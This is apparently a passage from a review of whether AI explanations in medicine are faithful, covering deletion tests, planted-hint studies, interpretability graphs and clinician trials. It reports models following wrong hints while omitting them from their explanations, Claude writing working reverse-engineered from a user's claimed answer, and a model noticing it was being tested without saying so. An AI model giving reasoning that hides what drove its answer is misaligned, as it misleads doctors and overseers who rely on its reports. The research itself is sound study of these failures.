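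Some of the changed answers may have had little to do with the deleted concept. In the newborn's case, the model inferred DiGeorge syndrome and hypoparathyroidism. Neither is among the patient's findings, so it is unclear what was deleted. A model's answers also vary by chance. Bolla and colleagues asked every question ten times without deleting anything, so their figures can be used to compare the changes after deletion with chance variation.

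| Model | Correct answers | Repeat runs that departed from the model's usual answer | Cited concepts whose deletion changed the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 79% | 8% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 72% | 17% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B) | 82% | 8% | 33% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 83% | 9% | 13% |
| MedGemma | 87% | 4% | 23% |
| OpenBioLLM | 55% | 27% | 28% |

OpenBioLLM's answers changed about as often when the question was repeated as when a cited concept was deleted. If chance affected the deletion test as much as the repeat runs, the deletions themselves had little effect. MedGemma's answers changed far more often after a deletion than on repetition, so most of its 23% probably reflects real dependence on the deleted concepts.

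Chance may also account for part of the correctness paradox. A model's low-confidence answers change easily, whatever is deleted, and are more often wrong. Bolla and colleagues found that the score was lower when a model's answers were more consistent (a correlation of −0.466). They interpret this as evidence that consistent answers come from stable shortcuts, but the same correlation would appear if the score partly measured how unstable the answer was before the deletion.

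### When several findings support one diagnosis

A more serious difficulty is that removing one factor may change nothing if another is enough, as with the model that flags a film for either a line or a drain. This is often true of good diagnoses. A single vessel leaving the heart already points towards DiGeorge syndrome, so a paediatrician could reasonably keep the diagnosis even if the baby's palate were normal.

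Suppose a model diagnoses pneumonia whenever a patient has at least two of four findings: fever, cough, crackling sounds in the lungs and a white patch on the X-ray. A patient has all four, and the model cites all four. This is a fair account, since each finding counts equally. Another model was trained on an exam question describing this patient and recognises it from the opening sentence. It cites the same four findings, but none of them affected its answer.

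| Findings deleted | Model that counts findings | Model that recognises the question |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | Pneumonia | Pneumonia |
| Any two | Pneumonia | Pneumonia |
| Any three | Another answer | Pneumonia |

Both models score zero on Bolla and colleagues' measure, although one explanation is true of its model and the other is false. A tester can tell the models apart only by deleting three findings at once. Bolla and colleagues acknowledge that a single deletion can leave redundant clues, and they recommend deleting several concepts together in future work. They add that the test can also err in the other direction, because a deletion may garble the patient description and change the answer for that reason.

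Redundancy could also explain why the score was lowest on easy questions, meaning those that most of the models got right. MiniMax scored 0.035 on easy questions and 0.382 on hard ones, though there were only 23 hard ones. An exam question is often easy because many findings point to the same answer. However, questions that the models had memorised would also be easy, and MedQA has been public for years. A hospital therefore can't use the 23.3% figure to work out how many of the stated reasons were false. The figure does show that a list of five findings gives a doctor little idea which ones would have changed the answer if removed.

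A graded measure can pick up influences that this test misses. If a patient loses one of several supporting findings, for example, the model's usual answer may become less frequent without being replaced. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) used a second language model to rewrite questions with one concept altered, measured how far the answers shifted, and compared this with how much the explanations implied that the concept mattered. On 30 MedQA questions, GPT-3.5's explanations had a faithfulness score of 0.50 (90% interval 0.18 to 0.77), where 1 would mean that the explanations gave most prominence to the concepts with the largest effects. The more capable GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored lower. On one question Claude scored −0.27, which means its explanations tended to stress the concepts that affected its answer least.

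Asking a second model for confirmation may not help much. Bolla and colleagues found that pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time, but the concepts they cited overlapped by only 8.8%. The researchers warn hospitals against treating such agreement as corroboration. The low overlap is hard to interpret, though, because one model's lists of concepts overlapped by only 3% to 14% when it was asked the same question repeatedly. A doctor who asked the same model twice would often see a different list of reasons, but some of the differences may be in wording, if "cleft palate" and "congenital dysmorphic features" count as different concepts.

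### A hint that the explanation leaves out

Another way to test an explanation is to add something to the prompt that could sway the model's answer and see whether the explanation mentions it. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro this way. These are commercial models whose internal numbers outsiders can't inspect. They gave each model 100 MedQA questions and added a line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B" that pointed to a wrong answer.

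| | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the wrong answer in the hint | 74% | 80% | 85% |
| Fall in accuracy (percentage points) | 65 | 69 | 74 |
| Explanations that mentioned the hint | Almost none | 51% | Almost none |

Redundancy can't explain this result. The patient's findings were the same with and without the hint, and most of the answers changed, so the hint must have changed them. An explanation that cites only the patient's findings therefore leaves out the factor that decided the answer. Afolabi and colleagues counted mentions of the hint with a program that searched for certain phrases. It may have missed a few subtle mentions, but hardly enough to change the conclusion.

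Doctors who adopt a colleague's diagnosis are expected to say so. A model may have good reason to follow a hint, since developers train it to follow instructions and a user who states the answer may be right, but leaving the hint out of its explanation can mislead. Suppose a referral letter says "probably migraine" but the patient is bleeding around the brain. A model that adopts the referrer's diagnosis and supports it with the patient's age and history of headaches appears to offer an independent second opinion when it has only repeated the first. Claude mentioned the hint about half the time, but it followed wrong hints about as often as the other models did.

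Afolabi and colleagues also tested whether the position of the correct answer influenced the models. They showed each model three worked examples in which the correct answer was always B, then asked a question whose correct answer was not B. The models wrongly chose B only 1% or 2% of the time. No explanation mentioned the position of the answers, but since position had almost no influence, the explanations omitted nothing important. Earlier studies had found that models had this bias. Afolabi and colleagues suggest that newer models may be more robust, or that exam questions may be too straightforward to reveal it.

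Their remaining test resembles Bolla and colleagues'. Each model gave up to five reasoning steps and supported each with an exact quotation from the question. The researchers blanked out one quoted passage at a time and asked again. The answer changed about 10% of the time, which they call a lower bound because they, like Bolla and colleagues, never removed several passages together. Because both studies altered the question and not the chain of thought, they show whether an answer depended on the facts the model cited, but not whether it depended on the reasoning the model wrote.

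Afolabi and colleagues also report that blanking out passages improved answers more often than it harmed them, which they regard as likely evidence that the explanations were unfaithful. This comparison is misleading because the two rates come from groups of very different sizes. ChatGPT-5 first got 8 questions wrong and 92 right. Judging from the published figures, blanking out a passage corrected roughly 33% of the wrong answers and spoiled 5% of the right ones. That added about 0.08 × 33 = 2.6 percentage points of accuracy and removed about 0.92 × 5 = 4.6, so accuracy fell by two points, as the paper reports. The model was probably least sure of the answers it got wrong, which would explain why they changed more easily. For the other two models, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

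Five physicians also rated the logical consistency, medical accuracy and similar qualities of the three models' replies to 30 patients' questions from an online forum. A physician who reads a reply can judge only whether it is medically sound, though Afolabi and colleagues describe these ratings as assessments of faithfulness.

### Splitting internal activity into features

Researchers who have access to a network's activations can look for the stated reasons inside it. The main obstacle is that each activation usually helps represent many unrelated concepts, and a concept such as "heart failure" is spread over many activations. *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Metzger, Patil and colleagues, 2026) explains for medical readers how a sparse autoencoder can separate these concepts.

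A researcher first chooses a layer of the language model and records its activations, x, as the model reads a large amount of text. The researcher then trains a second, smaller network, the sparse autoencoder, to turn x into a much longer list of numbers, c, and to rebuild x from that list. Training minimises

L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

where x̂ is the rebuilt version of x. The first term penalises poor rebuilding. The second adds up the sizes of the entries in c, so the autoencoder does best if it leaves most of them at or near zero. The number α sets the balance between the two. With so few entries active at once, each tends to stand for one recognisable thing. Finally, somebody reads the passages that activate an entry most strongly and gives it a name. Researchers call the named entry a feature.

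Metzger and colleagues imagine a model that reads a patient's notes and suggests acute heart failure. The active features might include "interstitial edema" (fluid in the tissue of the lungs), "cardiomegaly on chest x-ray" (an enlarged heart) and "Xarelto". A cardiologist would expect the first two. Xarelto prevents blood clots, and many patients with heart failure take it because they also have an irregular heartbeat. If the model's answer depended on the Xarelto feature, that feature would be a shortcut, like the chest drain.

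But the list of active features shows only that the model represents the drug at one layer, not that the answer depended on it. The features' names can also be wrong. Metzger and colleagues describe a feature that is active for "chest pain", "ST segment" and "troponin", which one physician might call "myocardial infarction" (a heart attack) and another "unstable angina". Troponin leaks from damaged heart muscle, and a raised level distinguishes a heart attack from unstable angina. A doctor who read the wrong label would misunderstand what the model had represented, even if the autoencoder had isolated the feature perfectly.

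### Tracing the features to an answer

An attribution graph also shows how features affect one another and the output. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) drew such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by their employer, Anthropic. They first trained a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to reproduce the calculations of the model's neurons using 30 million features. For each text they studied, they added a correction for the transcoder's errors. They then calculated how much each feature contributed to later features and to the next word, discarded the weak contributions, and manually grouped features with related meanings.

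The result describes the substitute model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed a group of features in the original model and checked whether the output changed as the graph predicted.

One case concerns a 32-year-old woman who is 30 weeks pregnant. She has severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, a blood pressure of 162/98 and slightly raised liver enzymes. Claude had to name one other symptom a doctor should ask about. Its most likely answers were visual disturbances and protein in the urine. Both are signs of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous disorder of pregnancy that does not appear in the text.

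In the graph, features for the pregnancy and the symptoms activated features for pre-eclampsia, which activated features for other signs of the condition, including disturbed vision. The pregnancy contributed most, followed by the blood pressure, and the other findings contributed weakly. Features for gallbladder and bile duct diseases were also active. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, Claude's most likely suggestion was instead to ask about loss of appetite, a common symptom of gallbladder disease.

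After answering, Claude wrote that the case strongly suggested pre-eclampsia and that visual disturbances were a warning sign. This reason broadly matched the graph. But a doctor could not have learned that from the text, because the explanation would have been just as plausible if Claude had only memorised that questions about pregnant women with headaches tend to end in "visual disturbances".

Another of their cases is less clear. A 45-year-old man has been tired and short of breath for a month, and his ankles swell by evening. Claude suggested asking about chest pain and listed its reasons, the first being that chest pain could indicate conditions such as a heart attack. The model's features for heart failure received input from the swollen ankles and breathlessness, as they should. Its features for a heart attack and related conditions received only weak input from his symptoms. Lindsey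 and colleagues could not tell whether the model had compared how likely chest pain was under each diagnosis.

Lindsey and colleagues also traced how a planted hint affected Claude's arithmetic. Claude had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, but it can't calculate that cosine directly. The user claimed to have worked out the answer by hand and got 4. In its written working, Claude gave the cosine as 0.8 and multiplied it by 5 to get 4, but the graph showed that it had obtained the 0.8 by dividing the user's 4 by 5. When the researchers changed the answer in the hint, Claude's working changed to match. On an easier problem, the square root of 0.64, the graph showed that Claude did carry out the step it had written, and a false hint did not alter the result. A graph can therefore show how a hint produced a step that looked like honest working, whereas Afolabi and colleagues could show only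 that the medical explanations left out the hint.

These are favourable examples. Lindsey and colleagues gained a satisfying insight from about a quarter of the texts they tried, and chose to publish successes. They say that even in those cases, a graph captures only a small part of what the model does. The graph also treats as fixed how the model moves information from one word to another, so it couldn't show why Claude used the user's hint. They describe the medical cases as simple, with textbook symptoms.

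### Attempts on medical models

Training a transcoder takes a great deal of computing, and a hospital that adapts a general model to medical text would need a new transcoder. Tan, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Transcoder Adaptation for Fine-Tuned Models*, report a method that takes less than a thousandth of the computing. They trained a small open model, Gemma2-2b, on medical questions, but changed only the parts that transcoders imitate. They could then adjust existing transcoders to suit the new model.

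Their graphs showed two parallel routes to a diagnosis, in which symptoms activated the name of a disease either directly or through intermediate medical concepts. When the original model correctly diagnosed diabetes, it relied mainly on the direct route, so a step-by-step written explanation would have described the route that contributed less. Lindsey and colleagues found the same arrangement when they asked Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas. "Dallas" promoted "Austin" both directly and through "Texas". Redundancy is therefore a problem inside the network too, because the model may still reach its answer by one route when the other is suppressed.

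Tan and colleagues conclude that medical training strengthened correct reasoning and weakened incorrect reasoning. But they identified the features for each by hand on only ten cases, and the trained model scored just 52% on a diagnosis test, up from 51%. Their method may be more useful than this finding.

*Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models* (Marinescu, Gruber and Fajardo, 2025) is a coarser study that maps roughly where five language models store knowledge about patients' ages, symptoms, diseases and drugs. An engineer could use such a map to decide which layers to examine, but like a heatmap, it shows only a location.

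Cost is another limit. Metzger and colleagues estimate that training one sparse autoencoder costs $1,000 to $4,000, and each layer needs its own. Physicians then have to name the features. Metzger and colleagues suggest that hospitals share this work and record where the physicians disagree. They recommend using sparse autoencoders as "post hoc auditing tools rather than clinical validation tools", since the features can reveal a possible fault but can't establish that a recommendation is right.

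### From complete accounts to readable summaries

By the end of 2026, two of the largest interpretability groups no longer had a complete explanation of a model as their main goal. Anthropic's team had long aimed to break models down fully into understandable parts, but this proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025).

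Translating internal activity into ordinary language has worked better. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that trains two copies of a language model together. One copy receives a list of activations and describes it in words. The other is trained to rebuild the activations from that description alone. If the rebuilt version is close to the original, the description must have carried much of the information. The method helped Anthropic's auditors notice when Claude Opus 4.6 had registered that it was being tested but had not said so in its output.

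A description can pass this test and still mislead a reader, because training rewards the two copies for rebuilding the activations and does not directly reward true or clear descriptions. The first copy could signal "heart failure" through its punctuation while the sentence discussed the kidneys, much as the text models that Jacovi and Goldberg examined could pass on a diagnosis through word positions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training, and they checked their main findings by other methods. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that turn activity into text, but Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

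Lindsey also recommends looking inside models because their written reasoning may be becoming a poorer guide to how they reach their answers. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The medical studies all tested models older than these, and hospitals that use newer models can't assume that better answers come with more faithful explanations.

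Some researchers are more hopeful about complete accounts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *I Can See Everything*, discusses a claim by Nick Cammarata of Goodfire that most neurons in large modern models have one main function, which would let researchers interpret them directly, without an autoencoder. Cammarata's preliminary audit of one model put the share at about 90%. Mowshowitz considers this an important result but doesn't think it means the problem will soon be solved, and several specialists found it less impressive than the headlines suggested.

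### What a doctor could read

For the pregnant woman, a display based on the graph might show that pre-eclampsia led to the suggested question, that the pregnancy and blood pressure counted most, and that gallbladder disease was the main alternative. Metzger and colleagues propose presenting such information as a flowchart or a few sentences, with its source and some indication of uncertainty. A doctor who learned that the blood pressure was a typing error would then know that the suggestion depended heavily on it. A written rationale that listed all five findings as equally important would not have shown this.

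But the doctor would be reading a summary of a graph of a substitute for the model, and each stage leaves out some information. In *Beyond Explainability*, a clear account of the case for colleagues, the radiologist Bardia Khosravi describes the graph as revealing the chain of reasoning behind the answer, and the result of suppressing the features as "causal understanding, not mere correlation". The suppression does show that the answer depended on the pre-eclampsia features. But Khosravi omits that most of the symptoms contributed little and that the graph is, in its makers' words, only a partial account. A doctor who read this summary might reasonably expect that removing the abdominal pain would change the answer, but the graph gives little reason to think so.

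Khosravi also points out an advantage of radiology. If researchers find a feature they believe represents pneumothorax, they can compare it with thousands of films that radiologists have labelled. They could then check whether the feature is active on films that show a drain but no collapsed lung. This is work for a system's developers or buyers, who could do it once, before any patient depended on the system. No one can yet produce a trustworthy graph for every patient on a ward round, because the method gives a clear picture for only one text in four.

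### Whether doctors should see a chain of thought

Lack and colleagues would prefer that doctors not see the model's reasoning at all. In November 2026 they argued that a chain of thought has the form of human deliberation, with assumptions, second thoughts and conclusions, and so encourages readers to treat the system as something that understands. Because many people also regard computers as precise and objective, the system looks like an expert worth deferring to. A clinician may then believe that they know how the tool reached its answer when they have only read plausible text.

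Lack and colleagues connect this with the standard courts and regulators use to judge doctors, which is what a reasonable physician would have done. A reasonable physician understands a tool well enough to know when to doubt it. They agree with London that this understanding comes from good clinical studies, which identify the patients for whom the tool tends to fail. A chain of thought doesn't give doctors this information but can make them feel they don't need it. Lack and colleagues also warn that a doctor who reads good reasoning about pneumonia may assume the model is equally competent with rarer diseases.

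The argument requires only that a chain of thought be an unreliable account of the model's reasoning, not that it always be false. Afolabi and colleagues' results with hints are good evidence that it is unreliable. The low scores in the deletion tests are weaker evidence, because redundancy could also explain them. The pre-eclampsia case shows that stated reasons are sometimes accurate, but this doesn't help a doctor who can't tell which ones are.

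Developers could still have reason to show a model's stated reasoning even if the model didn't use it, because the text makes claims about the patient that a doctor can check. If a model writes that a pregnant woman's platelet count is normal when her record shows that it is dangerously low, the doctor can catch a mistake that a recommendation alone would have hidden. Lack and colleagues reply in effect that the text may draw doctors away from the patient's own evidence. Only experiments with doctors can settle whether it does.

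Lack and colleagues raise two objections that would remain even if a chain of thought were perfectly faithful. The first is that a doctor may not reject a wrong answer even when given a faithful account of it, which is again a question about behaviour. The second is that medical judgement draws on many sources, including the examination, the patient's wishes and the doctor's experience, so no model output can justify a decision alone. The second point is true, but a blood test can't justify a decision alone either, and hospitals still give doctors the results.

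## How explanations change clinicians' decisions

Doctors may judge a model's answer by the quality of its explanation, and so accept a wrong answer or reject a right one. Researchers have measured how often this happens by giving clinicians and lay people a model's advice on medical cases, with and without explanations. The results depend heavily on whether the advice was right.

### Accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice

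Over-reliance means accepting a model's advice when it is wrong. Under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. An overall accuracy figure mixes the two. Let m again be the share of cases in which the model is right, and a₁ and a₀ the shares of its correct and wrong outputs that a doctor accepts. A more convincing explanation may raise both a₁ and a₀. If the question has a yes-or-no answer, so that a doctor who rejects a wrong answer always ends up with the right one, accuracy then improves only if

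m × (rise in a₁) > (1 − m) × (rise in a₀)

If an explanation makes clinicians ten percentage points more likely to accept both the model's correct outputs and its wrong ones, it helps when the model is right more than half the time and does harm when the model is right less often. The result of a trial therefore depends partly on how many wrong outputs the researchers included. A hospital where the model makes more mistakes than it did in the trial needs to know both acceptance rates, because the trial's overall figure won't apply there.

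In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (2024), Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues reported the rates separately. They asked 113 US radiologists whether each of 50 chest X-rays showed a lung lesion. Every radiologist saw a model's score, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap.

| | Score only | Score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 79.1% | 83.8% |
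| Films with a lesion that radiologists identified | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Correct advice accepted | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong advice overruled | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Hatherley and colleagues cite this trial in their defence of post hoc explanations. Radiologists with heatmaps missed as many lesions as those without, but raised fewer false alarms. Based on the published figures, they correctly cleared about 77% of healthy films with heatmaps and 68% without. The heatmaps reduced under-reliance on the model. Over-reliance appeared to increase, but this may be chance, since the model's accuracy figures imply that it was wrong on only five of the 50 films. If both changes are real and would hold elsewhere, the heatmaps would improve accuracy wherever the model was right on more than about 42% of films.

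Senoner and colleagues conclude that heatmaps also made experts more likely to overrule wrong advice, but this was true only of the factory workers in their other experiment, not of the radiologists. In that experiment, 48 workers at a Siemens factory inspected pictures of circuit boards. They overruled 96.9% of the wrong outputs with heatmaps, compared with 86.4% without them. A likely reason for the difference between the two groups is that a worker can usually see whether a component is missing at the highlighted spot, whereas a radiologist may look at a highlighted shadow and still not know whether it is a lesion.

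In a more recent trial, under-reliance was also the bigger problem, as participants lost more accuracy overall by rejecting correct AI advice than by accepting wrong advice. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) describes the trial, which was published in *The Lancet Digital Health*. Fifty radiologists and 75 less experienced clinicians and trainees each looked for bleeding on 50 head scans. They worked without AI, with a model's prediction alone, and with a prediction and markings on the scan. The advice was right 80% of the time, so participants had four times as many chances to reject correct advice as to accept wrong advice.

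When the advice was right and came with markings, the odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.84 times the odds without AI. That would raise an accuracy of 70% to about 81%. But because the comparison is with no AI, the figure includes the benefit of being told the right answer and doesn't isolate the effect of the markings. Participants rated the marked scans as slightly more useful than the prediction alone.

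### Text written to defend a label

Lay people and doctors may respond very differently to the same kind of explanation. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested both groups in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, which appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026.

The 623 lay participants each looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each showed a melanoma or an ordinary mole. The model was always right on ten of the 12. The 153 primary care physicians had a harder task. They typed in up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs of skin diseases, with a model that was right about 79% of the time. Xu and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to one of four kinds of output:

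- the model's prediction and its confidence
- a Grad-CAM heatmap
- three similar photographs from the archive with the same label as the prediction
- a short text giving reasons for the prediction

They also varied the order. Some participants made their own diagnosis before seeing the model's output, and others saw the output first.

Xu and colleagues generated the text by sending the photograph and the diagnostic model's label to GPT-4V, a separate language model that can read images, and asking it to explain the diagnosis. GPT-4V had no access to the diagnostic model's activations, so it could not report how that model had reached its label. If the label was wrong, GPT-4V still had to give reasons for it. In one case, the diagnostic model mistook an unusual but benign mole for a melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote, "The shape of one half does not match the other half." That can be true of a benign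 mole, but a lay reader who has just learned that asymmetry is a warning sign will find it convincing.

The table gives the change in lay people's accuracy, in percentage points, after they saw the model's output.

| Output | Model right | Model wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
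| Text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Text looks best in the last column only because the model was right five times out of six. Compared with the prediction alone, text raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the model was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the model was wrong. If those effects stayed the same, text would be better than the prediction alone only if the model was right on more than about 58% of photographs. With a model that was right half the time, text would lower accuracy by 3.9 points and the prediction alone would lower it by 3.0. Neither effect of text was statistically significant by itself, but text significantly widened the gap between the effects of right and wrong advice, as one would expect if it mainly made people more willing to agree with the model.

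Lay people also benefited from poor text explanations. Three dermatologists rated the explanations for accuracy and usefulness. When the model was right but the explanation was rated poor, text improved participants' accuracy by about 11 points more than heatmaps did. Participants apparently responded to being given any reasons at all and could not tell whether the reasons were good. When the model was wrong, text also weakened the link between people's confidence and their accuracy.

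With the model's help, lay people's accuracy rose by 11.1 points on ordinary moles but by only 0.5 points on melanomas, an increase that could be due to chance. The model therefore mostly helped them recognize harmless moles. Because a missed melanoma can kill, a tool for the public should be judged separately on cancers.

### Physicians and the same four outputs

Without help, the physicians' first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time. Accuracy rose by 25.8 percentage points with the prediction alone, 21.6 with a heatmap, 21.0 with similar photographs and 17.7 with text. In the MIT News article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe says that clinicians did best with no explanation. This is true of the averages, but the difference of about eight points between text and the prediction alone was not statistically significant.

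When the model was wrong, the physicians' accuracy changed by no more than about two points, whichever output they saw. Xu and colleagues think medical knowledge protected them. In Zewe's account, Xu says a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the model against it, while a lay person uses the explanation to form an opinion.

This is plausible, but the result is weaker evidence for it than it looks. Physicians who are right about one time in nine have very little accuracy to lose. A physician who switches from one wrong diagnosis to the model's wrong diagnosis has followed bad advice, but their accuracy does not change. Testing whether the physicians resisted the model's errors would require counting how often they adopted its wrong labels.

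A comparison with medical students avoids part of the problem, because 320 students did the same task. Xu and colleagues called participants "deferential" if they gave correct final answers only in cases where the model was right. After adjustment for other differences, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians. However, participants can also meet this definition because they lack knowledge. For example, a physician who ignores the model and is right 11.5% of the time has about a three-in-four chance of giving no correct answers in the two or three cases where the model is wrong, and so may count as deferential. For the same reason, it is unsurprising that deferential participants were less accurate before they saw the model's output.

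Text had one clear advantage for physicians, which was that their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. The correlation between the two was 0.49 with text, compared with 0.08 without AI. A doctor whose confidence tracks their accuracy has a better idea of when to ask a dermatologist. The benefit probably came from the clinical signs GPT-4V listed, which the physicians could compare with the photograph. It can't have come from understanding how the model worked, because the text contained no information about that. This is some of the best evidence that an explanation can help a doctor without matching the model at all, though the text didn't help physicians reach more correct answers.

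The order of presentation didn't change final accuracy, but it may have affected deference. Among physicians who saw text, the share classed as deferential was 19 points higher when the model's output came first. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Xu's department at Columbia, DBMI, presents this as a weak point in the physicians' resistance. But the 153 physicians were divided among eight groups, so 19 points amounts to three or four people. Xu and colleagues recommend asking doctors to commit to a diagnosis before seeing the model's output, which seems sensible, but this result alone doesn't show that doing so prevents errors.

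### Good descriptions of wrong diagnoses

The physicians in Xu and colleagues' study were not skin specialists, and their baseline performance was too low to show much harm. Participants had a higher baseline in an earlier trial, described in *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024). *Fool Me Once?* recruited 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not radiologists. Each participant assessed 80 X-rays, 20 with each of four kinds of output: the model's suggested finding alone, with a heatmap, with text, or with both. The suggestion was right 70% of the time.

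Three radiologists also graded how much of each explanation was clinically correct. An explanation can be correct when the advice is wrong. For instance, the text may accurately describe a cloudy patch in the lung that the model has mistaken for bleeding. Kayser and colleagues named the four combinations:

| | Advice wrong | Advice right |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation less correct | Revealing | Confusing |
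| Explanation more correct | Misleading | Convincing |

Across all the films, the four kinds of output led to about the same accuracy, but differences appeared when Kayser and colleagues separated right advice from wrong. When the advice was wrong, participants who saw text alone were 6.2 points less accurate than those who saw heatmaps and 7.3 points less accurate than those who saw both. In the "misleading" cases, text made participants 10.1 points more likely to agree with the model than if they had seen no explanation. In the "confusing" cases, the same tendency to agree helped, and participants who saw text alone were 6.6 points more accurate than those who saw heatmaps.

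In the "revealing" and "convincing" cases, accuracy was 6.3 points higher with text and a heatmap together than with no explanation. Perhaps the heatmap helped readers check which part of the film the text was describing. But a hospital can't limit itself to these cases. Kayser and colleagues could identify them only because radiologists had already graded both the advice and the explanation, and a doctor who had those grades would not need the model. Across all cases, the combination offered no significant advantage, and participants took longer with it, spending 43 seconds on a film compared with 36 seconds with no explanation.

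Clinicians' preferences would have been a poor basis for choosing which output to buy. Participants liked text best and heatmaps least, ranking heatmaps slightly below no explanation. They also thought the model was 17% less accurate with heatmaps than with text, although the same classifier made all the predictions.

The grades in this trial measure whether each explanation was true of the patient. Kayser and colleagues explicitly distinguish this from faithfulness, so a "misleading" explanation might have described the model's behaviour accurately. Their results show that true statements about a film can lead doctors to accept a false conclusion. This is a problem for the view that good clinical reasons are enough, because a doctor who checks each sentence of such an explanation against the film will find no errors.

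### Heatmaps that pointed to the fault

An explanation that exposes the model's actual fault might protect doctors even if clinical correctness doesn't. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial published in *JAMA* in 2023. They showed 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, test results and a chest X-ray. Participants judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause.

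Each participant saw some cases without AI, three with an ordinary model, and three with a model researchers had deliberately biased. About half of the participants saw heatmaps with the predictions. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heatmaps for the biased models highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. These heatmaps looked implausible because the models were flawed, so they should have been a useful warning.

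Participants were right 73.0% of the time without AI. The table shows the change from that baseline in percentage points.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased predictions did a good deal of harm, and the heatmaps prevented little of it. The difference of 2.3 points (after rounding) has a 95% confidence interval of −2.7 to 7.2, so it could be due to chance, or the heatmaps may have prevented more than half of the harm. The trial is good evidence that heatmaps don't reliably protect clinicians, but it doesn't prove that they never help.

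The interpretability gap may be part of the difficulty. When a heatmap highlighted the bones, clinicians had to notice that the bones were irrelevant to pneumonia, guess that the model was using them to estimate age, and realise that it was overestimating the risk in old people. A sentence such as "raised because the patient is over 80" would have spared them most of that work, but the trial did not include one.

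Senoner and colleagues suggest another reason why the benefit of heatmaps in this trial was only 1.5 points even with the ordinary model. Participants also saw biased models, whose strange heatmaps may have made them trust all the heatmaps less. If so, the clinicians could tell from the faithful heatmaps that something was wrong, but not which predictions to reject.

### Showing the model's record instead

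A doctor deciding whether to accept a model's output could be told how often the model has been right before. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Wang and colleagues, 2026) draws on a controlled study in which 272 participants received one of five kinds of information about an AI's performance. Telling participants the AI's overall accuracy did not improve their decisions, but telling them how it had performed on similar earlier cases did, especially when the AI was confident but wrong. Even so, they did not report understanding the system any better.

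This kind of information differs from the similar photographs in Xu and colleagues' study, which all had the diagnosis the model had just predicted and so could only illustrate the prediction. A record also counts the similar cases that the model got wrong, so it can give a doctor a reason to reject an output even though it doesn't describe how the model works.

The weak point is the word "similar". In the drain detector's test, 920 of the 1,000 films had no drain. The model flagged none of these and was right about 900 of them, because only 20 showed a collapsed lung. Suppose an emergency patient's film shows a pleural line and no drain. The model does not flag it, and the doctor asks for the model's record on similar films.

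| How the system chooses similar films | Similar films | Model right |
|---|---|---|
| By the model's own response | 920 without a drain | 98% |
| By what a radiologist sees | 20 with a line and no drain | 0% |

If the system compares films using the internal numbers of a network that responds only to drains, it will treat this patient's film as similar to every other film without a drain. The doctor would then see an excellent record and might send the patient home. A record based on films with a similar pleural line would have shown that the model could not be trusted here. But someone must first decide that the line and the drain matter, and people usually discover this by finding out what the model's output depends on. The record can therefore replace an explanation at the bedside, but choosing the right cases for it may still require one beforehand.

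It also requires enough earlier cases with confirmed diagnoses. Twenty films are enough to reveal a model that always fails. But if the model was right on 16 of them, its true accuracy on such films could easily be anywhere from about 60% to over 90%. For rare diseases, a hospital may have no useful record.

### What these trials leave untested

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), a review, found that 76 of 87 studies comparing people working with and without AI reported a positive outcome from its use. It also found that explanations and displays of uncertainty had both good and bad effects. One would expect this mixture if explanations often increase agreement with AI advice, whether it is right or wrong.

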